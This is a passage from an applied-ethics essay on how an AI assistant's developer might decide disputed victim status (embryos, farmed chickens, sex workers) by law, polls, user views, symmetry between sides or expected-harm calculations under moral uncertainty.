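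A developer could make an exception for seriously unjust laws, but deciding which laws qualify requires the kind of judgement that following the law was supposed to make unnecessary. The same majority also called *Roe v. Wade*, which had established the right to abortion, "egregiously wrong", while the dissenters thought the serious injustice was in overturning it. A developer who made an exception for segregation but not for abortion bans would be judging that the two differ. That judgement could be defended, since nobody can seriously doubt that the children in segregated schools had moral status.

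### Following the majority

The *Dobbs* majority left the question to voters, and a developer could consult them directly through opinion polls. Polls give a banker's opinion the same weight as a cleaner's. They also detect changes in opinion long before legislators act on them, and a company that follows them can say it isn't imposing its employees' morality on anyone.

On abortion, though, there may be no clear majority. In Gallup's American poll of May 2026, 48% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances, and 49% wanted it to be legal in only a few or none. A January survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found majorities for legality in all or most cases among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults, ranging from 56% to 73%. Part of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Gallup lets people choose "legal in only a few circumstances", which 32% did, and groups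 them with those who want abortion to be illegal. Pew reports a choice between legal in all or most cases and illegal in all or most cases. A developer who used polls would have to choose a question, and that choice could determine the result.

Public opinion also changes. In 2024, 54% of Americans told Gallup that abortion was morally acceptable. In 2026, 49% did, and 41% called it morally wrong. An assistant that helped only when a majority approved would have found the patient a clinic in 2024 and turned her away in 2026, although nothing about embryos had changed. If it refused only when a majority disapproved, it would have helped her both times, so whether she got help in 2026 would depend on which default the developer chose.

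Most Americans call pornography, the nearest item to sex work on Gallup's list, morally wrong. In a 2019 French survey, 74% said that prostitution is a form of violence. A rule based on these majorities would probably deny the woman her advertisement. But public opinion may follow the law. One organisation that defended the French ban before the European Court said that about 70% of Swedes now support punishing buyers, although as many as 75% had opposed the idea when parliament adopted it. If opinion does follow the law, a developer can't use it as a separate check on whether a law has identified the right victims.

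The Washington Times (2026) reports that 45% of Americans find medical testing on animals morally acceptable, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 2001. Yet 57% accept clothes made of animal fur, according to Newswav's *America grows more socially conservative*. An assistant that followed majority opinion would help a furrier but hesitate to help a scientist who tests medicines on mice. It is hard to find a moral theory that supports that ranking. Regan condemns both uses and Carruthers permits both, while Singer would be much more willing to allow an experiment that might cure a fatal disease than the making of a fur coat.

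Some of the confusion arises because these polls ask what is morally wrong, not whether anyone is harmed. Haidt found that people condemn some acts that they think hurt nobody. A developer who set the harm boundary by polling people on what is morally acceptable would therefore count disgust and religious disapproval as harm, though the boundary is meant to exclude them.

A better poll would ask people how an assistant should behave, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and twenty prompts and ranked four possible replies to each one. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Abortion leaflets and escorts'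 advertisements would fall into the first two categories.

OpenAI acknowledged that the results were limited because participants had to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, and the company had selected the prompts. It adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested and set others aside, so the public advised the company but did not decide. Rankings of replies also may not show whom participants consider a victim. Someone who thinks abortion kills a child might still rank a polite, accurate reply about clinics above a rude one, in which case her ranking would be evidence of her views on manners, not on abortion.

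Participants also scored what a reply should do or avoid. In the follow-up work by Guo and Wolfe, each score has a direction and a strength from 0 to 10, which records how much the person cares. Counting strength of feeling could improve on a simple majority. Sex workers, for example, are few, and this method would give more weight to the people with most to lose from a refusal. It can't do the same for embryos or chickens, because they can't give scores.

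### Beings that have no vote

A vote has some authority over the people who lose it, because they had a say and may win next time. The *Dobbs* majority relied on this when it wrote that women are "not without electoral or political power" and noted that women cast 55.5% of Mississippi's votes in November 2020. But fetuses, whose status divided the two sides, have no such power. A vote about fetuses or chickens shows what other people think of them, but gives them no reason to accept the result and no chance to reverse it.

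Babies can't vote, but majorities protect them quite well because voters' interests and feelings mostly favour them. Most adults love some child, and parents vote. The woman in *Vo* stood in the same relation to the baby she had wanted. Chickens have few such allies, and most voters gain from cheap meat. Voters have no personal stake in the safety of fetuses, since they have already been born, though some have strong feelings about them. This doesn't show that the majority is wrong about chickens or fetuses. But the people polled about chickens are largely the people who eat them, and we would normally discount the testimony of witnesses with such a stake in the answer.

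A developer could appoint people to vote on behalf of beings that can't, much as courts appoint guardians for children. It would first have to decide which beings get a representative and how many votes each one has, which means answering the question of their status before the vote. If every chicken had a vote, the chickens in the farmer's shed alone would outvote a small town. If votes went to species instead, thistles might get the same vote as chickens. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to keep "humanity in control" of AI. That aim is sensible, but it leaves animals out from the start.

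### Deferring to the user's own view

An assistant could instead ask only whether the user thinks there is a victim. The couples in Alabama regarded their frozen embryos as children, while another couple at the same clinic might regard theirs as spare cells. The assistant could help the Alabama couples claim damages for a child's death and help the other couple fill in a disposal form, without imposing a company's opinion about embryos on any of them. OpenAI already invests in letting people personalise its models and has suggested it might one day offer several defaults reflecting different value systems.

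Under this rule, the assistant would seem to help with all three requests, since people seldom ask for help with what they regard as an outrage, but sometimes they do. Suppose the patient believes that abortion kills a child, but wants one because she has three children and no money. On her own view there is a victim, so the assistant would have to refuse her, while it helped a woman who had no qualms. It would also refuse a farmer who worries about his birds, and write the plan for one who never thinks about them. The rule therefore penalises people for having scruples, and users would soon learn not to mention them.

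Taking the boundary from the user also removes it wherever the user denies that there is a victim. The man who wants to torture his cat can say that animals are machines, and the manager who wants to advertise four women can say that they are all happy with the arrangement. In the 1850s a plantation owner would have said that the people he owned didn't count, and he might well have believed it. Mill's principle limits what people may do to others, so it would limit very little if each person could decide who counted.

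A developer might try to save the rule by deferring to users only where reasonable people disagree. That would rule out deferring to the plantation owner today, though perhaps not in 1850. It also brings back the problem that defeated Rawls's defenders, since someone must decide which denials are reasonable. The developer could instead defer only when the user is the alleged victim, which would cover the woman who sells sex but not the patient or the farmer. Even in her case, the reason to defer is that she consents, and her opinion about who has moral status is irrelevant.

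Users can also disagree with each other about the same being. In two cases that came before the Convention's institutions, from Norway and Italy, a man complained that a woman had ended a pregnancy against his wishes as the prospective father. The institutions had to choose, and both times they upheld the national law that had left the decision to the woman. If such a couple shared an assistant that took each user's view in turn, it would book the abortion appointment when she asked and write a letter urging her to cancel when he asked.

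### Helping both sides alike

Doing both could itself be a policy. Many people would call it fair, and it fits the Model Spec's instruction to fulfil requests from "any point on the opinion spectrum". It is also easy to check, because a researcher can pair each request with one from the other side and compare the quality of the help.

| Request | Mirrored request | Who might object that the mirror harms them |
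|---|---|---|
| Find a clinic and book an abortion | A script for dissuading women from having abortions | Women it misleads or distresses |
| An escort's advertisement and screening routine | A bill to punish people who buy sex | Sex workers who would lose income or safety |
| A stocking plan for 20,000 chickens | A campaign to close the farm | The farmer and his workers |

As the last column suggests, the assistant has to think about harm here too. The campaign is the simplest of the three. If it succeeds, the farmer loses his business, but he has no more right to be protected from honest criticism than a candidate has to be protected from a better rival. The script is persuasion, which Mill always allowed, and the assistant should write it as long as it contains no false medical claims.

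The bill is a harder case because police would enforce it. The applicants in the French case said that such a law had driven them into isolation and, by reducing demand, forced them to agree to risks such as unprotected sex. Even so, the assistant should probably help draft it. A parliament has to debate and pass a bill before it affects anyone, and an assistant that wrote only one side's bills would distort that debate. Refusing would also mean deciding whether such laws cause these harms, a question on which the European judges found no agreement.

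Suppose, then, that the assistant helps with all six requests equally well. It has treated the two sides alike as speakers, but its help to each side has different effects on the alleged victims. Suppose, using invented figures, that it books appointments for 100 women and writes a script that persuades five of them to cancel. If embryos have no moral status, 95 women got the help they wanted and five changed their minds. If Lee is right, the assistant helped to arrange 95 killings, even though it also wrote arguments against them. Booking an appointment contributes directly to the abortion, whereas the script has no effect unless the woman reads it and agrees.

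Slavery is a clearer case because nobody disputes that it had victims. If an assistant in the 1850s had drawn up a slave trader's bills of sale and written an abolitionist's pamphlets with the same care, we wouldn't call it neutral about slavery. Helping someone argue against an act can't cancel out helping someone else carry it out. This point doesn't depend on embryos or chickens being like enslaved people, and the example doesn't show that they are.

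To balance help with an act, the assistant would have to help the other side act too. The nearest counterpart to booking the abortion is stopping it, perhaps by blocking the clinic door, and the nearest counterpart to stocking the shed is carrying the birds out at night. Both countermeasures are usually crimes, so the assistant would refuse to help with them. The law would therefore determine which side got help to act and which got help only to speak. In a state that bans abortion, the assistant could instead help an opponent report an illegal clinic to the police, but it could help a woman who wanted an abortion only with a letter to her legislator.

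Opponents can also do lawful things, and an assistant should be as ready to help with those. It could help a charity raise rent money for a woman who would keep her baby if she could afford to, find training for an escort who wants to leave, or work out what it would cost to buy the farmer out. Help of this kind is a closer match than a leaflet for the help given to the other side, because it can change what happens. But each of these plans needs the agreement of the person whose conduct the opponents object to, whereas the farmer can fill his shed with chickens without anyone's agreement.

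## Weighing harm by the probability that there is a victim

An assistant could rely on the law, a poll or its user to decide whether to treat a being as a victim, but many people are unsure whether it is one. Someone might think it unlikely, but far from impossible, that an early embryo matters as much as a child. An assistant could account for that doubt by giving a disputed victim weight in proportion to the probability that it is a victim.

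### Acting on a moral doubt

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, rather than about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who knows exactly what £20 would achieve if spent on malaria bed nets but doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) applied decision theory to doubts like hers. Lockhart concluded that in the vast majority of cases it is reasonable not to have an abortion. He added that if his argument worked, much of the philosophical debate about abortion would be unnecessary for practical purposes.

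Suppose Julia is tempted to speed round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road, but if someone is, she will injure them badly, and slowing down would only make her a little late for work. She should slow down. Harry is choosing his dinner and thinks that animals probably don't matter morally. The vegetarian dish would be only a little less enjoyable, but if he is mistaken about animals, eating meat is seriously wrong. If we should treat moral doubts like factual ones, Harry should choose the vegetarian dish, even though he thinks eating meat is probably harmless.

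The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from Frank Jackson to explain why it can make sense to act against the view one thinks most likely. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that it isn't the best drug. MacAskill and colleagues recommend a similar calculation for moral doubts, at least where the rival theories allow it. We multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by our confidence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

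### The formula and two worked examples

For an assistant, the calculation could look like this:

expected harm = P × W × S × N × D

- P is the probability that the being has moral status.
- W is its weight relative to a person, if it has moral status.
- S is the size of the setback.
- N is the number of beings.
- D is the difference the assistant's help makes, meaning the chance that the act would not happen without it.

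The assistant then refuses only if the expected harm is greater than the expected loss from refusing. This is no longer a strict harm boundary, since some harm can be worth accepting.

All the figures in the examples are invented. They measure every gain and loss in days of healthy human life.

In the patient's case, suppose first that an embryo with moral status counts as much as a person, and that an abortion deprives it of 80 years of life, or 29,200 days. Suppose also that one in a hundred women whom the assistant turns away gives up on having an abortion, so D is 0.01. The expected harm of helping is then 292 days multiplied by P. If the assistant refuses, 99 women in a hundred find a clinic some other way, and the time and worry this takes harms each of them as much as losing four days. The other woman has a baby she didn't want, which harms her as much as losing five years. The average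 harm of refusing is about 22 days per woman.

In the farmer's case, suppose again that a chicken counts one-hundredth as much as a person, and that life in the shed is as bad for each bird as losing 30 days of good life. With 20,000 birds and D again at 0.01, the expected harm is 60 days multiplied by P. If the assistant refuses, most farmers lose two days getting a plan elsewhere, and one in a hundred leaves the shed empty and loses income worth 100 days to him. The average loss is about three days.

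| Probability of moral status | Expected harm of booking the abortion | Expected harm of the stocking plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 days (help) | 0.6 days (help) |
| 0.1 | 29 days (refuse) | 6 days (refuse) |
| 0.5 | 146 days (refuse) | 30 days (refuse) |
| Verdict flips at | about 0.08 | about 0.05 |

On these figures, an assistant that was 90% confident that embryos have no moral status would still turn the patient away. But this result depends heavily on the other figures. If having an unwanted baby harms a woman by the equivalent of 20 years instead of five, the assistant should refuse only if the probability that embryos have moral status is above 0.26. If only one woman in a thousand gives up on having an abortion when the assistant refuses, the threshold is 0.2, because refusing then prevents very few abortions but still inconveniences everyone who asks. Refusing also delays the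 abortions that go ahead, which makes them worse on the gradualist view.

The size of the setback is disputed too. McMahan thinks an embryo has no present interest in its future, so on his view S is zero. Thomson disputes whether anyone is wronged, a question the formula leaves out. If McMahan and Thomson each have an independent 50% chance of being right, the expected harm falls to a quarter and the verdict reverses at about 0.3.

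P matters less for chickens because hardly anyone doubts that they can suffer. Most of the disagreement is about W. To illustrate ordinary morality, MacAskill and colleagues suppose that an animal's welfare counts one ten-thousandth as much as a person's. At that weight, the assistant should help the farmer even if P is 1. If chickens count as much as people, it should refuse him unless P is below one in 2,000.

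Besides helping or refusing, the assistant could offer the farmer a plan with fewer birds and better ventilation, which resembles drug A. A strict follower of Regan would still object, and a farmer who thinks only of his income might want more birds, but the plan avoids much of the possible harm at little cost. An equivalent is harder to find for the patient, because she will either have the abortion or not.

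### Why the formula fits sex work badly

The woman who wants an advertisement certainly has moral status and counts as much as anyone else, so P and W are both 1. People dispute S, including whether there is a loss at all, because they hold different theories of well-being.

We could instead assign probabilities to those theories of what is good for a person. MacAskill and colleagues point out that things like knowledge are good for a person in themselves according to some theories and bad according to none, so someone unsure which theory is right has a reason to promote them. This doesn't help much here, because theories that value the same things, such as security and love, can still differ on how much each is worth.

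The larger problem is that the gains and losses both fall on the escort herself. When an assistant weighs an embryo's possible loss against the patient's, it is at least considering someone other than the user. If it turned the escort away because her life would probably go worse, it would be overruling her about her own life, which the harm boundary was meant to prevent. As long as her consent is sound, she should weigh these probabilities herself.

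### Moller's argument from moral risk

The most careful application of this reasoning to abortion is Moller's *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011). He addresses people who have studied the arguments against abortion and think they fail. He says these people still have more to consider, because they might be mistaken, and the risk of a serious moral mistake is itself a reason not to act.

Moller first argues that such mistakes are likely enough to matter. To reject Marquis's argument about the loss of a future, for example, we may have to decide whether each of us is fundamentally an organism or a mind, or whether pregnancy is really like being connected to the violinist. People often get questions like these wrong, even when they know all the facts. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships and witnessed the trade's cruelty for years before he came to see the trade as repugnant.

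He then argues that we should care about the risk. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans that are identical except that plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. If Frank picks plan A to avoid the paperwork, he doesn't seem to care enough about doing wrong. Simon May had claimed that doubt of this kind is "normatively inert" unless someone produces reasons to think we are mistaken. Frank's case is a good reply to May, but it is an easy case, because Frank can be cautious by doing only slightly more paperwork.

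Moller thinks the weight a moral risk deserves depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much the agent would have to give up to avoid it, and how far she is responsible for facing the choice. It also depends on whether the alternative carries a moral risk of its own. In his view, nearly all the moral risk usually lies in having an abortion rather than in not having one, as it does with eating meat, since hardly anyone believes that a woman is morally required to have an abortion.

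MacAskill and colleagues reply that the risks are less one-sided. On some views it is wrong to bring even a fairly happy child into the world, perhaps because the planet is overpopulated, and the money and time a pregnancy takes could save lives elsewhere. Similarly, Stephen's point about pigs and bacon applies to cows and sheep that have pleasant lives. These points reduce the asymmetry without removing it, since few people are confident that a woman does wrong by having a baby. They also do little to defend the farmer. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the argument from uncertainty is basically right about factory-farmed chickens, although it still depends on a judgement that the birds' lives are not worth living.

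Moller concludes that most women have a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one", but that it can be outweighed. He also warns against applying the argument to the law. A woman who continues a pregnancy out of caution accepts the burden herself, whereas a legislator who bans abortion imposes it on other people. If abortion is permissible, the ban is a serious wrong, so the legislator takes a moral risk whether she bans abortion or allows it.

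An assistant is in much the same position as the legislator, because if it refuses to book the appointment, the patient bears the consequences of its caution. Moller's argument is therefore something for the patient to consider, and an assistant could reasonably describe it if she asked for help deciding. It gives the assistant much less reason to refuse her request.

### Birch's proportionate precautions

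In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) deals with doubts about which beings can feel without multiplying probabilities. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can have experiences such as pain and pleasure, and is good enough to help us design precautions. His framework's three principles are that we should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, that it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate, and that an informed, inclusive and democratic process should decide what is proportionate.

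Birch suggests a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, who would hear from experts and then talk in groups of 10 to 25. They would ask four things about each proposed precaution:

- Is it permissible in principle, given the society's values?
- Does it reduce the risk enough?
- Does it avoid costs that go beyond what is reasonably necessary?
- Is it consistent with how the society treats similar risks?

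Experts would estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk, and citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable. Birch wants to prevent what he calls a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own moral priorities into apparently technical advice. For the same reason, he rejects any single unit for trading off one being's welfare against another's, such as the days of healthy life used in the worked examples.

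Birch's proposals suit the farmer's case well. All adult vertebrates are sentience candidates, so the farmer may not ignore his chickens' suffering. A panel could compare lower stocking densities with better ventilation or a ban on crowded sheds. When it asked about consistency, it would also find that European law protects laboratory chickens and farmed ones unequally. But Birch's principles concern suffering, so they would give a panel no reason to object if the farmer raised happy birds and killed them painlessly.

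They say little about the patient. Birch counts fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, because some serious theories of consciousness require only brain structures that may be working by then. The patient's embryo hasn't reached that stage. Birch also thinks the ethics of abortion depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, not on sentience. He mentions that someone could develop a parallel idea of a "personhood candidate", but leaves that for another occasion. Many people who object to the patient's request would say the main question is whether the embryo is a person.

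Birch thinks organisations could run their own panels, so a developer could use one to decide which precautions its assistant should suggest to farmers. This would improve on an opinion poll, because the members would hear the evidence and have to justify the cost of the precautions to the people who would pay for them. The members could also invite representatives of animals to join. But the original members would all be human and could decline to invite anyone. Birch accepts this because he thinks people will have more confidence in a panel that expands by choice. The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel haven't heard its discussions, so it is unclear why they should accept its conclusions, especially if it recommended something as drastic as compulsory veganism. Birch replies that panels should advise elected representatives, who could reject their advice,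 but a developer's customers have no such representatives.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous harms

When we multiply each harm by its probability, a very unlikely harm can outweigh all the others if it is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but gives a 1% chance to a moral theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of an infinite wrong is still infinite, so by this calculation he should let ten people die.

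By the same reasoning, the slightest chance that killing an embryo is infinitely wrong would be enough reason to turn the patient away. But it may also be infinitely wrong to make a woman stay pregnant, and then the calculation gives no answer. Even without infinities, a small probability can dominate the calculation when enough potential victims are involved. Suppose a user wants help spraying a field that contains a billion insects. If there is a one in a thousand chance that insects have moral status, each would then count one ten-thousandth as much as a person, and each would lose a day of good life, the expected harm is equivalent to a person losing 100 days of good life. That is more than three times the figure for the abortion when P is 0.1.

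MacAskill and colleagues reply that this happens with factual uncertainty too. For instance, there might be an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way to handle that possibility either. They add that an absolutist theory might only rank acts from better to worse, without saying how much worse a lie is, so it could no longer swamp the other theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers further remedies, such as limiting how much value anything can have. The problem isn't special to moral doubt, but an assistant still has to answer the user with the field. In practice a developer would probably ignore probabilities below some level, which it would have to choose.

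### Comparing values across theories

The formula also assumes that different moral theories measure harm in the same units. Suppose Harry is unsure whether animals count one ten-thousandth as much as people or exactly as much. MacAskill and colleagues point out that, on the second view, animals might matter 10,000 times more than on the first, or people might matter 10,000 times less. They think it is reasonable to have some confidence in either interpretation.

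On their figures for Harry's dinner, if equality means that animals matter more, Harry should avoid chicken once he thinks there is about a 1% chance that equality is true. If it means that people matter less, he can keep eating chicken until he is about 99% sure of equality. The farmer's case has the same ambiguity, but it didn't show in the worked example because the value of a day of human life was held fixed.

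Harry could divide his confidence between the two versions. The version on which animals matter more will then usually determine the result, because much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues find this somewhat plausible, but they worry that if Harry has very little confidence in that version, a tiny probability will again determine the result.

### Who bears the cost of caution

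Caution about embryos places a heavy burden on pregnant women and none on most other people. The formula adds the patient's losses to everyone else's, so it could yield a recommendation that a few women each give up years of their lives to avoid a harm that may not exist. Birch's method handles this better, because the panel has to ask whether it could justify the burdens to the people who bear them. When discussing pain relief for fetuses during later abortions, he says that women's voices must have appropriate weight.

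The objection is much weaker in the farmer's case. He can pass part of the cost of a less crowded shed on to his customers, who can eat something else if the price goes up. A developer could therefore, without contradicting itself, ask its assistant to be more cautious about chickens than about embryos, even if the developer thought the two equally likely to matter.

### Whose probabilities

Lee would put the probability that an embryo has moral status close to 1, and Derin would put it close to 0. Nobody can check either figure against experience the way we can check a weather forecast. A developer that chose 0.05 would be telling Lee that he is almost certainly wrong. On the original figures, its assistant would book the appointment at 0.05 but refuse at 0.1. Polling the public for a number would have all the difficulties of following majority opinion.

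People may also choose their probabilities to suit conclusions they already hold. Moller noticed that philosophers were willing to consider his argument when his main example was vegetarianism, but were openly hostile when it was abortion. He suggests that the cases may really differ, or that philosophy departments may lack political diversity. Either way, a company's staff probably share this tendency.

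Defenders of the method can reply that an assistant often doesn't need an exact figure. If a shed plan with fewer birds does better for all reasonable values of P and W, the developer can recommend it without settling what chickens are worth. Uncertainty also gives the developer a reason to find out more. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation that could spend $10 million on either preventing malaria or freeing hens from cages. Its leader thinks there is only a 1% chance that a cage-free year for a hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy year for a person. On their figures, she should still be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn for certain whether it is. She can't buy certainty, but the example suggests that a company whose assistant advises very large numbers of people should spend something on studying who can be harmed.

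Even with these replies, the method is open to the charge that it settles the question by fiat, because someone has to choose the numbers. That choice is easier to overlook than an openly stated rule because a threshold of 0.08 looks like a measurement. If the verdict in the patient's case depends on whether someone entered five years or 20 as the harm of an unwanted baby, that person has decided the case. Still, a developer that published its figures would be easier to argue with than one that published only a rule. Lee could say why he thinks 0.05 is far too low, and a woman who had been through an unwanted pregnancy could say what the five-year figure leaves out.
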